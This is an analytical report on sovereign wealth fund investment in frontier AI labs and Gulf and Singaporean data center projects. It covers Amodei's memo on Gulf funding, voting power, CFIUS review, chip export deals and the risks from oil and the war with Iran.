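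War has complicated the rest of the plan. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country instead of building them on one campus, and may put some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The full 5 GW would also strain the power supply, since it could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

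### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and France

HUMAIN, the PIF company that also invested in xAI, plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia. At the prices that Kohli and colleagues give, the shells alone would cost about $48 billion to $84 billion, and the equipped data centers $126 billion to $186 billion. To help pay for them, HUMAIN was planning in September 2026 to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That would cover at most about 5% of the cost of the shells. PIF, lenders and tenants would have to provide nearly all the rest.

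QIA's main project is a $20 billion joint venture between Qai, the AI company it owns, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. The venture, announced in December 2025, is meant to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The partners did not say how much of the $20 billion would be equity or how they would split that equity. If half were debt and they split the rest equally, QIA would pay $5 billion.

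MGX's largest known European project is Campus AI in France, a venture with the French AI company Mistral and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance. The project therefore involves money from two governments. Varghese reports that the campus is planned for up to 3 GW and that Mistral will get priority access. When the partners presented the first site, near Paris, in 2025, they expected it to open in 2028.

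### GIC and Temasek

Singapore's funds have mostly bought into companies that already build and run data centers. In October 2024, GIC and CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension money, formed a joint venture with the American data center company Equinix. The three planned to invest more than $15 billion in the United States, including debt, and to add over 1.5 GW of capacity. GIC has 37.5% of the equity, so it would pay about $5.6 billion if none of the $15 billion were borrowed and about $2.8 billion if half were. In 2025, GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority led a $1.6 billion investment in Vantage's Asia-Pacific business.

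Temasek's biggest data center holding has been ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, which it owned through a subsidiary. In February 2026, the subsidiary agreed to sell its 82% stake for S$6.6 billion (about US$5 billion) to the investment firm KKR and the telecom company Singtel. Temasek owns about half of Singtel, which would own a quarter of the business after the sale. Temasek would keep an indirect interest of roughly an eighth while taking most of its money out. Counts of new investment exclude sales like this one, so they can overstate how much a fund's exposure to data centers has grown.

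### Announced totals and working capacity

The rows below shouldn't be added together because Aligned is part of the partnership's $100 billion program. A dash means no reliable figure is public.

| Project | Announced total | Sovereign part | Operating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States | $500bn | MGX: under $9.5bn of the first equity, estimated from press reports | Part of the Abilene campus |
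| AI Infrastructure Partnership | $100bn, including debt | Under $30bn | Aligned's existing sites |
| Aligned purchase | $40bn, plus $5bn for expansion | Undisclosed | Part of 6.4 GW |
| Stargate UAE | $30bn, 1 GW | Undisclosed | First 200 MW still awaited on October 26 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Over 6 GW | Undisclosed | – |
| QIA and Brookfield | $20bn | Undisclosed | – |
| Campus AI, France | Up to 3 GW | Undisclosed | None; first site planned for 2028 |
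| GIC, CPP Investments and Equinix | Over $15bn, 1.5 GW | GIC: about $5.6bn at most | – |

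## What do the funds and the labs get from each other, and does the money buy influence?

The funds get a share of the labs' growth, and Gulf funds also get help building an AI industry at home. The labs get money, though Anthropic could probably have raised most of what it got from sovereign funds from other investors. No public evidence shows that a sovereign fund has changed a frontier lab's decisions. The funds have few formal powers, so any influence would come mainly from a lab's hope of further investment and from its business with the fund's government.

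### What the funds want

Singapore's funds mostly want returns. GIC manages the country's reserves, and its task is to preserve and increase their purchasing power over decades. GIC (2026) called its Anthropic investment an example of its "lifecycle investment approach", which means backing a company while it is private and staying invested as it grows. Temasek invests for long-term returns too, although it also owns large Singaporean companies such as Singtel. Neither fund needs Anthropic to build anything in Singapore for the investment to pay off.

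The Gulf funds want returns too. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying Anthropic shares over several rounds had kept the average price attractive. MGX also owns stakes in three rival labs, so it doesn't have to guess which will win.

The Gulf funds also want to reduce their countries' dependence on oil and gas and to build AI capacity at home. The first aim is PIF's official purpose under Vision 2030, the Saudi government's economic plan. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a global rush into AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Its co-founder G42 wants to export AI services from the UAE, and HUMAIN and Qai are meant to build similar industries in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. With data centers, Gulf countries can use their plentiful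 energy to sell computing power as well as fuel.

These aims can conflict. A fund that only wanted returns would back data centers wherever they earned most, while a fund that also wants to build a national industry may accept less profit for a campus at home or pay more for a stake that comes with a partnership. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive decided a particular deal.

### Amodei's message to Anthropic's staff

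The frankest account of what a lab wants from the Gulf is an internal message that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent to staff in July 2025. He said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, estimated that there was a "truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East, easily $100B or more". He wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He admitted that the investment would enrich "dictators" and that he wasn't "thrilled" about it. But he thought a company could hardly run on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

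Amodei defended taking Gulf investment but still opposed building large data centers for training AI there, because a government with powerful AI hardware on its territory could use it for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. A shareholder with no say in the company can do neither, so Amodei wanted investments that were "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*).

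Amodei also described a collective action problem. If every lab had refused Gulf money, none would have lost ground to the others. Once rivals had accepted it, a lab that refused alone would fall behind without denying the region's governments any money. He called this a "race to the bottom" and wrote that Anthropic was now "stuck with it". The strength of this argument depends on how far Anthropic would have fallen behind without the money.

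Less than a year later, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and warning against authoritarian governments, above all China's. In the Intercept article *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accused the company of a double standard. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive and authoritarian monarchy, owns part of Anthropic. He says the company seldom acknowledges this in public.

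The omission is real, but the announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 round, which GIC (2026) also published, names MGX among the significant investors. Amodei's message contains an answer to the rest of the charge: a small stake doesn't let Abu Dhabi decide how Anthropic develops AI, so democracies can stay in the lead even if Abu Dhabi owns one. That answers the objection about control but not the one about profit. MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion shows how much Anthropic's success can enrich an authoritarian government, as Amodei had admitted it would.

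### Did Anthropic need the money?

Anthropic's 2026 filing casts doubt on the claim that the company needed sovereign funds' money. By Mowshowitz's reading of it, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. If sovereign funds supplied around a tenth of the money raised, Anthropic would still have had well over $100 billion without them.

Sovereign funds may have supplied less than a tenth of Anthropic's funding. Two days before GIC announced the $30 billion round of February 2026, MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). If MGX supplied less than $1 billion, that was at most about 3% of a round it co-led. Most of its $20 billion gain must then have come from other purchases, probably earlier and cheaper ones, and a tenth is too high an estimate.

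Many other investors wanted the shares. The announcement of the $65 billion round in May named more than 20 besides GIC, MGX and Temasek, including Fidelity, Blackstone and T. Rowe Price. GIC, the sovereign fund with the largest known investment in Anthropic, isn't from the Gulf, so the Gulf money that Amodei's message was about is an even smaller part of the total.

In Amodei's defence, he was writing before Anthropic's three largest private rounds, which brought in $108 billion, and couldn't have known how easily the company would raise it. A large cash balance also isn't necessarily spare. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with a company that has money in the bank.

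Even so, Anthropic can meet its bills for some time. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from September 30, 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the concurrent private share sale. Added to the $131 billion, that makes about $248 billion, or three and a half times the year's commitments. Gulf money probably helped Anthropic get better terms, because more bidders usually mean a higher price, but the company didn't depend on it.

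According to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026), MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds in early October 2026 that would invest as much as $10 billion in OpenAI's latest round, a third of the $30 billion OpenAI was seeking. Investors normally negotiate the price through a lead investor, but OpenAI set the valuation itself, at about $1.4 trillion before the new money. It later had to accept less, but the Emirati investors stayed in, so OpenAI probably depended on them more as the round shrank.

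### Votes and board seats

A sovereign fund has almost no formal power over Anthropic. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%. The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four.

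MGX has very little voting power in Anthropic. It bought some of its shares in the public offering, where the company sold only Class A stock, the ordinary voting kind (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon and Google hold about 28% of all shares, in a class with no general vote. If MGX owns 2% of Anthropic, all of it in Class A, it has about 1.4% of the general vote. The founders could outvote MGX even if every ordinary shareholder sided with it.

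Outside investors can't control the other labs either. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit foundation appoints the board. xAI's former investors now own small stakes in SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

### Access to information

Large investors in private companies often negotiate the right to see financial reports before anyone else. The sovereign funds haven't published their terms, so it isn't clear what they receive. Varghese reports that MGX's directors reviewed its holdings in October 2026 and noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. They could have learned that from the press, so the review doesn't show whether MGX sees financial reports early.

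MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), so anything confidential that the labs tell MGX as an investor could reach the head of a foreign security establishment. MGX could also learn about one lab's plans while negotiating with a competitor. Revenue figures would be of limited use to a government, but details of a model's design or security would be far more valuable. There is no public evidence that any fund has received such details.

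Anthropic's listing narrows this channel. American securities rules generally forbid a listed company to give some investors important information before it tells the public.

### The promise of future money

Amodei thought the most likely source of influence was the next funding round. He wrote that an investor who might take part in it has "soft power", which makes a company's other limits a bit harder to keep. He worried that the largest investments might require further concessions. Even without a threat, a lab's managers may avoid upsetting a government whose money they hope to receive.

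One event in 2026 is evidence against such influence at Anthropic. In September, the company reported that a UAE-linked operation had used its Claude models against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans. The operation ran around 300 fake social media accounts, ghost-wrote testimony for the United Nations and compiled files on European lawmakers and journalists, according to *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026). Anthropic was willing to embarrass the UAE's government even though MGX, a UAE fund, was a shareholder. MGX still bought more shares in the listing two months later.

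Amodei's lobbying is weaker evidence. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that in November he was still urging Congress to strengthen export controls. Stronger controls could hurt the Gulf if they covered its chips, but he has long aimed this argument mainly at China.

Neither example settles whether the money buys influence, because soft power would mostly affect what a company chose not to do, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had little to fear from losing one investor. OpenAI had more reason to be careful, because its funding round was shrinking and its largest investor was probably a UAE group.

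### Commercial ties

In the Gulf, state groups that invest in a lab are often its business partners too. G42 co-founded MGX and leads Stargate UAE, in which OpenAI is a partner. HUMAIN invested in xAI two months after the two companies announced a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia. A dispute in one relationship could affect the other. Amodei wanted to avoid such ties when he separated financial stakes from data centers.

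Anthropic has closer links with Singapore. In October 2026 it opened an office there and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The same government owns GIC and Temasek, but that alone doesn't make the agreement a favor to them, since Anthropic signed a similar one in 2025 with Britain, which has no sovereign fund among Anthropic's main investors.

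Anthropic's suppliers have more leverage than any sovereign fund does. Their contracts set the conditions for drawing on promised financing and the consequences of not paying rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The same caution applies to the Gulf partnerships.

### How the United States reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A smaller stake falls under this power if it gives the investor at least one of three things:

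- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
- a say in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

The committee normally can't review a stake of 1% or 2% with none of these rights, even if a foreign government owns it. The "purely financial" investment Amodei describes is therefore close to what American law already treats as harmless. State ownership matters more for large purchases. An investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49% must notify the committee before buying 25% or more of the votes in such a company. No sovereign fund holds close to 25% of the votes in a frontier lab.

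A full review can take 45 days, followed by a 45-day investigation and 15 days for the president to decide. The committee can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block it or order a sale. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the government had forced a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small Californian chip company. Reviews are confidential, so the public usually can't tell whether the committee has examined a particular stake in a lab.

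Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the rules on smaller stakes, but Gulf and Singaporean funds are not. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries, on the condition that they limit their ties to America's adversaries. In May, the Treasury said it would collect information from regular investors in advance so that it could review their deals faster. How quickly the United States approves a Gulf fund's investments could therefore depend on how much business the fund does with China.

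### Chips in exchange for investment

The Gulf's AI plans depend on American chips, which need export licences. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework that would give the UAE access to advanced chips for its 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE would tighten its protections against diversion of the technology and build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

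Reuters reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Emirati investment in American data centers is partly a payment for access to chips, so Abu Dhabi might accept a poor return on a project if it secured more export licences. The arrangement also gives Washington influence over the UAE, because the United States can slow or stop the licences. The UAE would find it much harder to replace the chips than the labs would to replace most of its money.

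Critics of the deal feared that China would get the chips or rent time on them. G42 had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei for years before it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and cut those ties. Another fear was that a host government could steal a model or use its control of the site as leverage. Amodei opposed large training centers in the region for this reason.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that smuggling was easy to detect because the chips sit in racks that weigh about two tons, and an inspector could walk in and count them. He also argued that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from Huawei instead.

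Counting chips would show whether any were missing but not who was using the rest over the internet, so it addresses only part of the objection. The argument about Huawei was also weak in 2025. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, less than half of what the UAE alone hoped to import. A better reply is that American companies would run most of the capacity and could control who used it. That reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't protect the data centers from attack. After the Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites, Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) called it uncertain whether the alliance would bring the region economic dynamism or "acute vulnerability".

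### What could reduce the supply

Gulf funds ultimately depend on oil and gas income. Global SWF's managing director, Diego Lopez, predicted in January 2026 that funds reliant on oil would face "another tough year". Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia planned to refocus its spending because of low oil prices and delays to its largest projects.

The war with Iran then added a different risk. War can raise the price of oil while making it harder to export, and the net effect differs by country. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can pipe some of their oil around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. Qatar and Kuwait have no such route, so QIA's and Kuwait's investments are more exposed to a long disruption. Governments may also want their funds to pay for repairs, defence and budget deficits before buying more foreign shares.

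Investment has held up so far. The Gulf funds' investment reached a record in the first half of 2026, which included the first months of the war, and MGX closed its fund above target that July. Investment could still fall later, because funds can draw on savings or borrow for a while after their income drops. MGX is partly protected because its investors have already made binding commitments.

A Saudi cutback would do little direct harm to the frontier labs, because PIF's only large known investment in one is HUMAIN's $3 billion in xAI. It would do more harm to HUMAIN's own data centers. A cutback by Abu Dhabi would matter most to OpenAI, which had not yet completed its funding round in November and, according to Stanciuc, has put off its stock market listing until 2027 at the earliest.
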